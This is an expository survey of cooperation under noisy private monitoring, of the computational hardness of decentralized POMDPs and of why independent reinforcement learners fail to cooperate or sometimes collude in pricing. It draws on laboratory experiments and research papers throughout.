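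Suppose Ana and Ben both cooperate in 95 percent of steps and both defect in the rest. A player who defected whenever cooperation was due would gain an average of 0.475 per step. With γ = 0.9 and reports that are wrong 45 percent of the time, no scheme can deter an average gain above 0.13, so this much cooperation is impossible. If reports are wrong only 10 percent of the time (ε = 0.1), the limit rises to 1.7, so noise alone doesn't rule out this much cooperation. These limits don't depend on the players' ability to find a scheme.

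### What people do

Aoyagi and colleagues tested how people cope with private reports in a laboratory at New York University. They paired 206 students at random to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After every round, the game ended with probability 0.1, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. Students changed partners after each game, and each played about a dozen games or more.

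Each student played only one of three versions. Under perfect monitoring, players saw what the other had done. In the noisy versions, each action produced a signal that was wrong 10 percent of the time. Under public monitoring, both players saw both signals, and under private monitoring, each saw only the signal about the other. Expected payoffs were the same in all versions. The cooperation rates in the table come from the last four games, when the students had experience.

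| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both players chose the same action | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and receiving a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Despite the theoretical difficulty, the students cooperated as much under private monitoring as under perfect monitoring. After the first round, they also matched each other's actions 12 percentage points more often than they would have by choosing independently.

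A *lenient* strategy doesn't start punishing after a single bad signal, which fits the reasoning that one bad signal is probably an error. Students using the most common cooperative strategy under private monitoring kept a running score of good and bad signals and cooperated as long as the score was not negative. Another cooperative strategy was to defect forever after three bad signals in a row. About 27 percent of students always defected. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat (copying the other's last action) were important under perfect monitoring but rare under private monitoring.

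The students were not playing the simplest belief-free strategy, which requires a player to respond more strongly to noisier reports to deter defection. With these payoffs, the probability of cooperating should be 0.29 higher after a good signal than after a bad one under perfect monitoring, and 0.37 higher under noisy monitoring. The actual differences were 0.35 under perfect, 0.25 under public and 0.30 under private monitoring, so people responded less strongly to noisy signals. In the published 2019 version, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the harm from noise.

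After each game in the experiment, the students saw every action both players had taken and every signal, an advantage that employees rarely have. They could therefore learn how often bad signals were false and what strategies other people tended to use.

Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that noise reduced cooperation. At Purdue University, 80 people played a game with a 0.9 chance of continuing after each round. For 44 of them, payoffs were exact: 48 each if both cooperated, 25 each if both defected, and 60 for the defector and 13 for the cooperator if only one defected. The other 36 had a random amount between −24 and 24 added to their payoffs in every round. A cooperator who received 30 could not tell whether the other player had cooperated and noise had lowered a payoff of 48, or had defected and noise had raised a payoff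 of 13. Players with noisy payoffs also learned whether the other's payoff was above or below a benchmark they had chosen before the game.

Players cooperated 68 percent of the time without noise and 40 percent with it. Both groups started at about the same level, 57 and 61 percent in the first round of the first game, but by the last three games cooperation was at 68 percent without noise and 37 percent with it.

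Evans and Sesmero also paid players to state their beliefs about what the other had done. With noise, players were wrong in 15 to 17 percent of all rounds and in about a third of rounds with an ambiguous payoff. Always defecting was the most common strategy in this group, while tit-for-tat was the most common without noise. Players who expect their own defections to go unnoticed have less reason to cooperate, and those who suspect that others are defecting undetected may defect first.

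The two experiments found similar rates of cooperation with private information, 46 percent in New York and 40 percent at Purdue, but different rates with perfect monitoring, 46 percent in New York and 68 percent at Purdue. In New York, payoffs were equally random in all versions, so only information differed. At Purdue, payoffs were predictable under perfect monitoring, so some of the fall in cooperation may reflect people's response to random payoffs. Defecting was also more tempting at Purdue. On the scale of Ana and Ben's game, where the payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, the gain from defecting was 0.52 at Purdue and 0.36 in New York.

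The temptation to defect may affect whether shared information helps people cooperate. In the *Private Monitoring Revisited* experiments, which used several payoff levels, people cooperated more with public signals than with private ones only when cooperation was costly and brought little benefit.

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave players signals whose correlation depended on their actions, which in theory makes cooperation easier to sustain. Many players took the correlation into account, but they cooperated no more than a control group with independent signals, because the control group was more lenient.

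## How hard it is to compute optimal play

A planner who knew every rule of the Organization game could find the best policies by working out what every combination of the employees' policies earns, but there are far too many combinations to check, even with two employees and a plan only three steps long.

After each step, Ana sees one of three order counts and receives one of three reports about Ben, so she has nine possible observations. Over three steps, she acts after zero, one or two observations, which gives 1 + 9 + 81 = 91 possible histories. Her own past actions add no histories because a deterministic policy fixes them. With three actions available after each history, she has 3⁹¹ policies, or about 2.6 × 10⁴³. If she saw only the order book, she would have 13 histories and about 1.6 million policies.

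| Steps | Histories, orders only | Policies, orders only | Histories, orders and reports | Policies, orders and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 81 | 10 | 59,049 |
| 3 | 13 | 1.6 million | 91 | 2.6 × 10⁴³ |
| 4 | 40 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 820 | about 10³⁹¹ |

In a company of four, each employee gets three reports per step, and the number of three-step policies for one employee has 3,170 digits.

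A problem with many possible policies isn't always hard. If only Ana made decisions, she could work backwards, choosing the best action for each of the 81 final histories, then for the nine before them, then for the first step. She would make 91 small choices instead of comparing 3⁹¹ policies. Similarly, a planner can choose a pair of actions for each of the 13 histories separately when two employees see only the order book, because they always know the same things.

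Private reports remove this shortcut. When Ana gets a report that Ben chose self, her best action depends on what Ben is about to do, which depends on a report she can't see. So the planner can't choose Ana's action after one report without knowing Ben's action after every report he might have received, and Ben's actions depend on Ana's in the same way. An exhaustive search would have to compare about 7 × 10⁸⁶ pairs of policies.

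### Worst-case results

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved how hard it can be to decide whether some policy, or some joint policy, reaches a given total reward in a fixed number of steps, when there are fewer steps than states (*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, journal version 2002, online copy 2013).

| Who decides | Model | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
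| One agent that sees the state | MDP | P-complete |
| One agent that does not see the state | POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete |

A computer can solve any problem in P in time polynomial in the problem's size. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory, but the known algorithms for the hardest of them take exponential time. For problems in NEXP, a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class.

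Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. The worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. If the game has no last step, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

The proof uses the puzzle of covering an n × n grid with tiles so that all neighbouring tiles fit. A short description can specify a huge grid, because n is written in binary. Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a game for two agents. Each agent sees a randomly chosen square and picks a tile for it. Both agents lose a point if they choose different tiles for the same square or tiles that don't fit on neighbouring squares.

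The agents can be sure to lose nothing only if both have memorised the same valid tiling. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the game takes about 40 steps, but each policy has to specify tiles for more than a million squares. A single agent who saw both squares could pick two tiles that fit without needing a complete tiling, so the difficulty comes from splitting the information between agents. Bernstein and colleagues found that with three or more agents the problem stays NEXP-complete even if their combined observations always reveal the state.

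Separate rewards don't make the problem easier in general. Every Dec-POMDP is also a POSG, so a method that solved every POSG would also solve the hardest Dec-POMDPs. Finding an equilibrium instead of the optimum can also be hard, even though there can be many equilibria. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, show that computing even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard unless the agents share some information and their combined observations are informative about the state. This holds even when the agents' rewards are identical or exactly opposed.

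These are worst-case results. A complexity class describes how the time or memory needed grows across a whole family of problems, so it doesn't apply to one company with a fixed staff and a fixed number of steps. Many families are also easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified classes of team problems that range in complexity from NEXP down to P, including some goal-directed problems that an algorithm can solve optimally in polynomial time.

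### Planning with what everyone knows

Agents usually have some information in common, and a planner can use it to shorten the search. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed the coordinator method that Garrido-Merchán describes. The method applies to teams, whose agents share one objective.

In the introductory example, two agents act once. Each sees a common signal and a private signal, both with two possible values, and chooses between two actions. A policy sets an action for each of the four combinations of signal values, so each agent has 16 policies and there are 256 pairs of policies.

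The coordinator sees only the common signal and gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule that chooses an action based on the agent's private signal. Each agent has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs. The best pair for one value of the common signal doesn't depend on the pair chosen for the other value, so the coordinator compares 16 pairs for each value, or 32 in total.

With more steps, the same idea applied to Ana and Ben works like this:

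1. The planner separates what both employees know, such as the orders so far, from what only one of them knows, such as the reports each has received.
2. The coordinator, who sees only the orders, keeps a belief about everything else, including the company's health, the latest actions and both employees' private reports.
3. At each step, the coordinator gives each employee a prescription, such as "choose group if your latest report was self, and otherwise choose balance". The employees apply these rules to reports the coordinator can't see.
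4. When the next order count arrives, the coordinator updates the belief by Bayes' rule, taking into account the prescriptions used.

The coordinator is a single decision-maker who faces a hidden state and whose actions are pairs of rules, so the problem becomes one POMDP. The planner can solve it by working backwards. The team can then do without the coordinator, because Ana and Ben both see the orders and know the plan, so each can work out the coordinator's belief and both rules. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every plan for the coordinator matches a joint policy for the original team with the same expected result, and vice versa.

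The method also removes the need to reason about beliefs about beliefs. Ana doesn't know what Ben will do, but she knows the exact rule he will use, and both calculate the same shared belief. This works only if each knows the other's rule. In the I-POMDP approach, Ana has to infer Ben's rule from a list of candidates.

How much computation the planner saves depends on how much information is common. If the employees saw only the orders, prescriptions would just be actions, and the coordinator would need only a belief about the company's health. With private reports, the number of possible prescriptions grows at every step. By the third step, Ana may have received any of nine pairs of reports, so she has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible prescriptions. For each belief the coordinator might hold, it must choose among about 387 million combinations of prescriptions for Ana and Ben. If they remembered only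 their latest reports, there would be 729 combinations at every step, but the best plan of this kind might earn less than one that uses all their reports.

Improving one agent's policy at a time while the others keep theirs fixed takes less computation. The process stops when no agent can improve alone, which may happen at a poor equilibrium.

### A learning method for Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) used the coordinator idea to train Hanabi players. Before each turn, a neural network acting as the coordinator uses only public information to pick a rule for the player about to act. All players use the same random seed, so they all know which rule it picked.

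Suppose the rule is "give a hint if your partner's newest card is playable, and otherwise discard". If the player discards, the partner can conclude that their newest card is not playable. Under the rule "always discard", the partner would learn nothing from a discard. So what players learn from an action depends on what the rule prescribes for the other cards the acting player might have seen.

There are too many possible deals to track exactly, so the method approximates the shared belief by treating the cards as independent. In two-player games it scored 24.174 points on average, about 9 points more than the best earlier learning methods. The best known score for players who cheat by looking at their own cards was 24.9. The method's beliefs about the hidden cards were 40 percent less uncertain than beliefs based only on the literal content of the hints.

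Such a method has less public information to use in the Organization game than in Hanabi, where every action is public. Employees share only the order book, which reflects the net effect of everyone's choices.

### What fails when rewards differ

In the Organization game, unlike in a team, an employee may earn more by ignoring the coordinator. The planner therefore can't just pick the prescriptions with the highest total payoff. Each employee's prescription also has to be a best reply to the others', so the planner has to solve a game at every stage.

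Secret deviations also make the shared belief wrong. Suppose the company has two employees and its health is equally likely to be medium or high. They act, and orders stay at "several". What they should conclude depends on the plan:

| Planned actions | Probability that health is now high |
|---|---|
| One group, one balance | 1 |
| Both balance | 0.5 |
| One self, one balance | 0 |

If the plan was for Ana to choose group and Ben to choose balance, health should have risen by one level. If health had started at high, orders would have become "many", so it must have risen from medium to high. But if Ben secretly chose self, health didn't change, and he earned 4 instead of 2 with the illustrative payoffs. If Ana trusts the plan, she is certain that health is high, while Ben knows that the probability is only 0.5, and Ana doesn't know that their beliefs differ.

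Liu and Zhang can plan backwards for agents with different rewards if the belief based on common information is the same whatever strategies the agents have used. This holds, for example, if agents share all their observations and actions one step late. It doesn't hold in the Organization game, where the same orders can support three different beliefs. Even when the condition holds, their general result for agents whose interests partly conflict is an approximate *correlated equilibrium*, a weaker goal than a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random device recommends actions, and no agent gains by disobeying.

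### Learning without knowing the rules

Garrido-Merchán warns that a method that works for planning may not work for learning, and calls this the most common source of confusion in the area. The coordinator needs the game's probabilities to update its belief, but a learner has to discover them. Yang and Doan (2026), in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, add that the coordinator would have to search a continuum of possible beliefs, even with a finite number of states.

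Recent theory therefore replaces the exact belief with a short memory of recent events. This works if old observations soon stop mattering. Liu and Zhang ensure this by assuming *observability*, meaning that whenever two beliefs about the state differ, the observation probabilities they imply must differ by at least a fixed fraction γ of that difference. (This γ is not the discount factor.) If agents also share enough information, their algorithm learns an approximate equilibrium using data and computing time that grow *quasi-polynomially*, roughly like n to the power of log n. At n = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰, which is still very large, though far smaller than 2ⁿ, about 10³⁰¹.

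The Organization game fails this requirement. Medium and high health produce the same order count and the same private reports, so the fraction is zero.

Agents might also learn what to tell each other. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies teams that can share information at a cost. Computing optimal play remains PSPACE-hard in general if some agents don't know what those who influence them knew when they acted, since high costs may prevent the team from sharing enough to fix this. Employees in the Organization game are in this position. If each agent does know what those who influence it knew, the paper gives quasi-polynomial algorithms under further conditions. One is that agents decide what to share using only common information. If that decision can depend on private information, the problem is NP-hard, so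 it probably has no polynomial-time solution.

Other results cover agents with different rewards, but only in *potential games*. In such a game, a single function changes by exactly as much as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Yang and Doan show that learners with a finite memory approach a Nash equilibrium in these games if they share some information. Their average distance from equilibrium, measured as the most any agent could gain by deviating, has two parts. One shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of updates, so four times as many updates halve it. The other comes from compressing the past, and more training doesn't remove it. The proof assumes that agents know the exact advantage of each action, which real learners have to estimate.

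*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a method that needs no communication between agents, and its computation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents. The method assumes that each agent has its own state, which only that agent's actions affect, and that the agents interact only through their rewards. The employees all share one company, so this result doesn't cover them either.

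The Organization game may not be a potential game. Leaving the bonus aside, a single step is one, because when one agent changes its action, the sum of all the individual rewards plus the group reward changes by the same amount as that agent's own reward. Over several steps, this no longer holds if colleagues react to what they observe. If Ana switches to self and Ben later responds by switching too, the change in Ben's individual reward counts in the sum but not in Ana's reward.

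### Whether test problems require this kind of reasoning

Learning programs often do well on benchmarks that are formally Dec-POMDPs. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested whether this success shows that the programs have learned to reason about hidden information. They used 37 common scenarios, including simple navigation, simulated combat, robot control, the kitchen game Overcooked and Hanabi. They trained agents with and without memory, using two standard algorithms, and compared their scores over ten runs.

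They also measured whether one agent's information helps predict another agent's action, beyond what that other agent already knows. To rule out chance, they repeated these measurements after shuffling the actions.

| Finding | Scenarios out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Memory reliably raises the score | 16 |
| An agent's private information helps predict a teammate's action | 26 |
| Agents coordinate their actions within the same step | 24 |
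| An agent's past helps predict a teammate's later action | 30 |

In all 37 scenarios, the trained agents' actions depended partly on the past, but in 21 of them this brought no reliable gain. Memory helped in every navigation and combat scenario and in none of the 16 Overcooked ones. Navigation was the only group in which every scenario showed all four properties, and it had only three scenarios.

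These results describe what two algorithms learned, so they don't show what the tasks require. Memory did not significantly improve performance in Hanabi, although the 2018 method scored far higher than its predecessors by drawing inferences from past actions. Tessera and colleagues attribute the result to their algorithms' failure to use memory.

The Organization game was not among the 37 scenarios. Published descriptions of the game differ, and whether optimal play requires memory depends on which one is right. According to the follow-up paper by He and colleagues, employees need to know only the current order count and their own role. Each employee then has 3³ = 27 policies, so a planner could check all 729 pairs for a two-employee company in moments.

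In the 2021 description, employees have to tell medium health from high, which takes memory. Under either description, private reports become useful only when an employee might not follow the plan.

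## Why independent learners often fail to cooperate

A planner who knows the rules can calculate what a joint policy earns, but employees who don't know them have to learn by trial and error. The simplest way is for each to learn alone. An independent learner's computation doesn't grow with the size of the group, while the computation for methods that use everyone's states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022, *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*).

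Many independent learners use *Q-learning*. The learner keeps a table of estimates Q(o, a), each for the total discounted reward from taking action a after observation o. When it takes action a, earns r and then observes o′, it moves Q(o, a) part of the way towards

r + γ · max Q(o′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes *explores* by taking a random one. Under suitable conditions this finds the best policy for a single agent that can see the state. Several agents with a hidden state can go wrong in more than one way.

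### Partners who keep changing

In an earlier example, two colleagues each earn 0 if both keep an old procedure, 10 if both switch to a new one, and −5 if only one switches. Suppose Ana learns while Ben is still experimenting and choosing each procedure half the time. The new procedure then earns her 2.5 on average and the old one −2.5, so her estimates favour the new one. If Ben later settles on the old procedure, the new one earns her −5 and the old one 0. The ranking has reversed under the same rules, and her estimates are out of date because they reflect Ben's earlier behaviour.

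In this game, the new procedure is better for Ana only if Ben chooses it more than a quarter of the time. If both colleagues usually follow the old procedure and try the new one a tenth of the time, each finds that the new one earns −3.5 on average and the old one −0.5. Both then give up on the new procedure, even though it would earn each of them 10 if they both used it.

Even if the other agents keep their policies fixed, the learner generally faces a POMDP. To make the problem an MDP, in which the latest observation is enough to act optimally, Yongacoglu and his colleagues assume that the learner sees its own state and how the other agents are distributed across states, and that the other agents all use the same policy. These assumptions may not hold in the Organization game, where employees can't see the company's health and may have different roles.

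### States that look alike

A learner can also fail without partners. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) studied an agent that earns 1 for moving between a left and a right position and −1 for staying put. In one version, the agent's sensor was useless because it gave the wrong position half the time.

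If the agent uses only its latest observation, it can do no better than choose at random, for an average reward of 0. A learner that explored a lot reached this policy. One that explored little did much worse. It chose left almost every time, got stuck on the left at −1 a step, then switched to choosing right almost every time and got stuck there. When Barfuss and Mann let the agent remember its last action, it learned to alternate and earned the maximum of 1 after at most two updates. Their equations assume unlimited experience between updates, so the swings may be milder in learners that update after every step.

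The order count "several" causes a similar problem in the Organization game if the optimum differs between medium and high health, as it does in the 2021 description. An employee who acts only on the current count must treat the two levels alike. Memory helps only partly, because two counts of "several" in a row still don't tell the levels apart.

### One choice among many

Under the majority rule, one employee's choice matters only if the others are nearly tied. Suppose every colleague chooses self or group with equal probability, and Ana considers switching from self to group. With an even number of employees, n, she has an odd number of colleagues, so the closest they can come to a tie is a difference of one. Her switch changes the outcome only in that case, which has a probability of

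2 · C(n − 1, n/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where C counts the ways to choose which colleagues pick group. For four employees this is 2 × 3/8 = 0.75, and for a hundred it is about 0.16.

| Employees | Switch changes the outcome, colleagues evenly split | Switch changes the outcome, colleagues choose group 60% of the time | Tries of each action needed to notice the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 7 |
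| 10 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 290 |

The last column gives the number of tries after which the average difference in company health between Ana's two actions is twice its standard error, assuming that her colleagues are evenly split and that she can see the company's health directly. With four employees, her switch also helps if all three colleagues chose group, because it makes the choice unanimous.

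With the illustrative payoffs, Ana gives up an individual reward of 3 each time she switches, however large the company is. But her switch raises the expected group reward in that step by 0.375 with four employees and by only 0.08 with a hundred. Any other benefit has to come through the switch's effect on the company's health.

Dilution gets worse as colleagues become more cooperative. If 99 colleagues each choose group 60 percent of the time, the group outcome is nearly certain, and Ana's choice matters about once in 46 steps. She and everyone else can then learn from experience that choosing self does no harm.

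### Benefits that arrive late

Choosing group can raise health without changing anything the employee sees. Suppose health is very low, the penalty is 2.5, and Ben chooses self, Chloe group and Dev balance. If Ana chooses group, health rises to low and she earns 0 + 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. If she chooses self, health stays very low and she earns 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is 2 more. But reaching low health saves her the penalty in the next step, which is worth 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 now, so group is the better choice even without later benefits.

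A Q-learner that sees only the order count would get this wrong. Orders are meager at both levels, so it uses the same estimate of future value for both actions. That estimate cancels out when the actions are compared, and the update favours self by 2. The same thing happens when health rises from medium to high. Only two of the four upward steps, from low to medium and from high to very high, change the order count.

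*Policy-gradient* methods can avoid this error. They make an action more likely if a high total reward followed it, so they can credit an action for avoiding the penalty even though the orders stayed the same. But that total also reflects everything colleagues did in the meantime.

### Errors that look like betrayal

In Ana and Ben's game of private reports, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1.5. Suppose both have learned to copy the action the other took, according to their latest report. If reports are accurate, they keep cooperating and each gets a payoff of 1 per step. If Ana receives a false report that Ben defected, she defects in the next step. Ben receives an accurate report of her defection and defects in the step after that.

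Starting from full cooperation, the probability that a player cooperates after t steps is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2ε)ᵗ. At the Organization game's noise level of ε = 0.2, this probability falls to 0.54 after five steps. At ε = 0.01, it takes about 34 steps to fall to 0.75. In either case, the players' long-run average payoff is 0.5, half of what they could earn.

Noise also reduces what an agent gains by cooperating with someone who copies its reported actions. Ana's cooperation raises the probability that Ben cooperates next by 1 − 2ε, which is worth 0.9 × 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) to her. Once ε exceeds about 0.31, this is less than the 0.5 she gives up by cooperating, so she learns to defect even though Ben rewards cooperation. Below that level, her best reply is to cooperate whatever the reports say, and if she learns this, Ben can defect without losing her cooperation.

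### Failures in experiments

The Organization game has all these difficulties. He and colleagues trained four employees with *independent actor-critic*, where each agent has its own actor and critic but keeps no beliefs about the others. Across five runs, these agents converged to a suboptimal policy, whereas agents that kept such beliefs learned the optimal one.

Independent actor-critic also performed worst of the methods in the two-employee game. Dilution can't explain that result, because with two employees a switch from self to group always changes the outcome. The changing partner, the ambiguous orders, the delayed benefits and the noisy reports remain possible causes, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

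Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated one difficulty more cleanly. Two agents move around a grid, each with a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1 if both doors are open. The first agent to use the key therefore has to drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other one left it there. Malenfant and Richards call this kind of unseen favour a hidden gift. An agent loses no reward by dropping the key after using it, so the agents' interests don't conflict.

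Malenfant and Richards trained nine algorithms, all using networks with some memory. Some were independent learners, while others used centralised critics or combined the agents' value estimates into one. Agents acting at random open both doors in only a few percent of episodes, and all nine algorithms ended up doing so less often. Many had stopped dropping the key altogether. Malenfant and Richards then gave several of the algorithms more information.

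| What each agent sees | Independent policy gradient | Specialised multi-agent methods |
|---|---|---|
| Its surroundings | Below random | Below random |
| Also whether its door is open and whether it holds the key | Below random | Below random |
| Also its own last action | Well above random | Below random |

An agent that can't see its own past actions cannot connect the later reward with having dropped the key. Once the independent policy-gradient agents could see their past actions, they learned to drop the key, though their success varied widely. A correction that takes the partner's learning into account made them more consistent. The most consistent version used only the agent's own policy, but it requires a reward that splits into individual and collective parts.

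Simple independent agents beat more elaborate methods with shared critics, so independent learning was not the main obstacle here. But it was not enough for success either. An independent version of *proximal policy optimisation*, which limits how far each update can change a policy, failed even when it had the agent's past actions. Malenfant and Richards suspect that this limit works badly when rewards change as the partner learns, but they did not establish the cause.

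### When noise helps

Barfuss and Mann found a social dilemma in which uncertainty makes independent learners more cooperative. In each step, two agents face either a prisoner's dilemma or a *stag hunt*, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. The two games are equally likely, and the agents' actions don't affect which comes next. *Non-linear dynamics of multi-agent reinforcement learning in partially observable environments*, a shorter account of the work, gives the payoffs:

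| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 each | 5 each |
| Only one defects | 6 for the defector, −1 for the other | 2 for the defector, −1 for the other |
| Both defect | 0 each | 0 each |

Agents that can see which game they face defect in the prisoner's dilemma. They may cooperate in the stag hunt, which gives them an average of 2.5. Now suppose each agent's observation of the game is wrong with probability ν. An agent that sees "prisoner's dilemma" and defects against a cooperator gains 1 if the observation is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. Its expected gain is

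(1 − ν) · 1 − ν · 3 = 1 − 4ν

so cooperating is better once ν exceeds 0.25. In the simulations, the learners could reach full cooperation and an average reward of 5 above a critical noise level. From some starting points they still ended up defecting, and a little noise made them worse off than none, because they defected in stag hunts they had mistaken for prisoner's dilemmas.

Noise about which game is being played helps independent learners cooperate only if both agents are uncertain. If one sees the game perfectly and the other is very uncertain, the uncertain agent learns to always cooperate. The informed agent defects in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in the stag hunt, earning 5.5 on average, while the uncertain one earns 2. Noise about the game helps because the agents no longer know when defecting would benefit them, whereas a false report about a partner's action can start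 a round of retaliation.

### Pricing programs that learn to collude

The best-known case of independent learners cooperating involves sellers who keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two Q-learners in a version of the Green–Porter cartel. Each chose one of 15 output levels, and the price depended on total output and on demand, which was randomly high or low. Neither could see the other's output, and each chose its own using only the last price. The discount factor was 0.95, and each session ended once neither strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

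Across 1,000 sessions, the learners earned on average 76 percent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring over ordinary competition. Similar learners that could see each other's past output earned 80 percent. With larger demand shocks, the figures were 72 and 84 percent. The noisy public signal therefore reduced cooperation but did not eliminate it.

The learners couldn't use Green and Porter's price wars of fixed length because they remembered only the last price, so they couldn't count how long a war had lasted. Instead, the lower the last price, the more each produced. After a fall in price, both raised output and then gradually reduced it as the price recovered. Calvano and colleagues found such price wars both after they forced one learner to produce more and after weak demand, as the theory predicts.

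Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question whether learners like these really deter each other. They studied an earlier pricing game by Calvano and colleagues in which both sellers see past prices. They trained 1,024 pairs and then stopped all learning. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67. When they forced one seller to cut its price for a period, the rival usually cut its price too, and the deviation was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. This looks like punishment, but further tests pointed elsewhere:

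- In 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price *increase*.
- Against a scripted opponent that would have kept prices high until someone undercut it, 77 percent of the sellers undercut it within four periods.
- When sellers from different training runs met, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13.
- A seller that planned the best possible response to its trained partner could have earned 17.5 percent more on average.

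In 89 percent of pairs, prices settled into the same pattern from any starting point, so their recovery after a deviation is not evidence of a threat of punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the sellers had stopped exploring and never discovered the profitable deviations. In five pairs trained under the original stopping rule, the gain available from deviating was smaller but still 10.4 percent. Their audit doesn't cover the game with the noisy price, where Calvano and colleagues also used forced deviations to show punishment.

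The way learners update their estimates can also produce high prices without any threat. A Q-learner normally updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. *Spontaneous coupling* is a link between two such learners' estimates that can keep both at high prices. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports a proof that this collusion disappears if learners update their estimates for all actions at once. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, reports that sufficient exploration also prevents collusion, and finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing.

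Theoretical results nevertheless show that independent learners can collude. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which high prices persist, for any number of Q-learning firms and any finite set of prices, and gives a lower bound on the probability that high prices will emerge. It also describes Possnig's (2023) result that actor-critic learners choosing quantities reach a collusive equilibrium with positive probability if they use more information than the last price.

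Better public information doesn't always help learners cooperate. Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, trained pairs of Q-learning sellers that could see past prices but not whether demand was high or low. A third party either told them the level of demand before they set prices or told them nothing. In theory, patient sellers should earn more if they know demand, because they can charge the best price at each level. At the demand levels in the simulations, two colluding sellers can together earn at most 17 a period with the information and 16 without it.

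Patient learners earned more without information about demand, and impatient learners earned more with it. In theory, the opposite should happen in both cases. Impatient sellers should do better without the information, because cheating is most tempting when they know demand is high. Wang and Ye found the same reversal with a second model of demand.

One possible reason is that a learner with less information has fewer situations to learn about and a simpler strategy to coordinate. Calvano and colleagues suggest this explanation for a related result. When demand was constant, learners that saw only the last price earned 90 percent of the collusive gain, while learners that saw both outputs earned 84 percent, although the price revealed total output exactly. A learner with less information also has a smaller table of estimates, so it tries each entry more often.

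### What theory can guarantee

In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) ask whether independent learners can at least do well individually. They measure an agent's *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned with the best single policy in hindsight. In one-step games that agents play repeatedly, simple independent algorithms drive average regret toward zero. The agents' average play then approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a weaker form of correlated equilibrium in which nobody gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations.

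Games with changing states are harder, even when every agent can see the state. Foster and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that every agent's average regret vanishes, even with only three agents and known rules. The proof assumes that finding Nash equilibria in ordinary games is hard, as most researchers believe. If the agents don't know the rules, the episodes they need grow exponentially with the number of agents. This second result doesn't depend on that assumption.

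Both results hold even if one central program controls all the agents, provided the agents must randomise independently of one another in each episode. Lack of communication during learning therefore doesn't cause the difficulty. Other algorithms let agents learn mostly on their own and then use shared random numbers to extract an equilibrium from what they learned. Independent algorithms can also achieve low regret by a weaker standard that compares them only with policies that use the current state and ignore history. The hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out success in a particular game.

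Agents can also have low regret without cooperating. When a company has very low health and at least three employees, everyone always choosing self is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody has any regret.

Yongacoglu and his colleagues have more positive results for a weaker goal. In their model, many agents affect one another through the group's distribution across states. They show that if all agents hold their policies fixed, each agent's value estimates converge under mild conditions, even if the agent sees only its own state. Those estimates may be wrong about the real game, so Yongacoglu and his colleagues call them *subjective*. In a *subjective equilibrium*, every agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own estimates.

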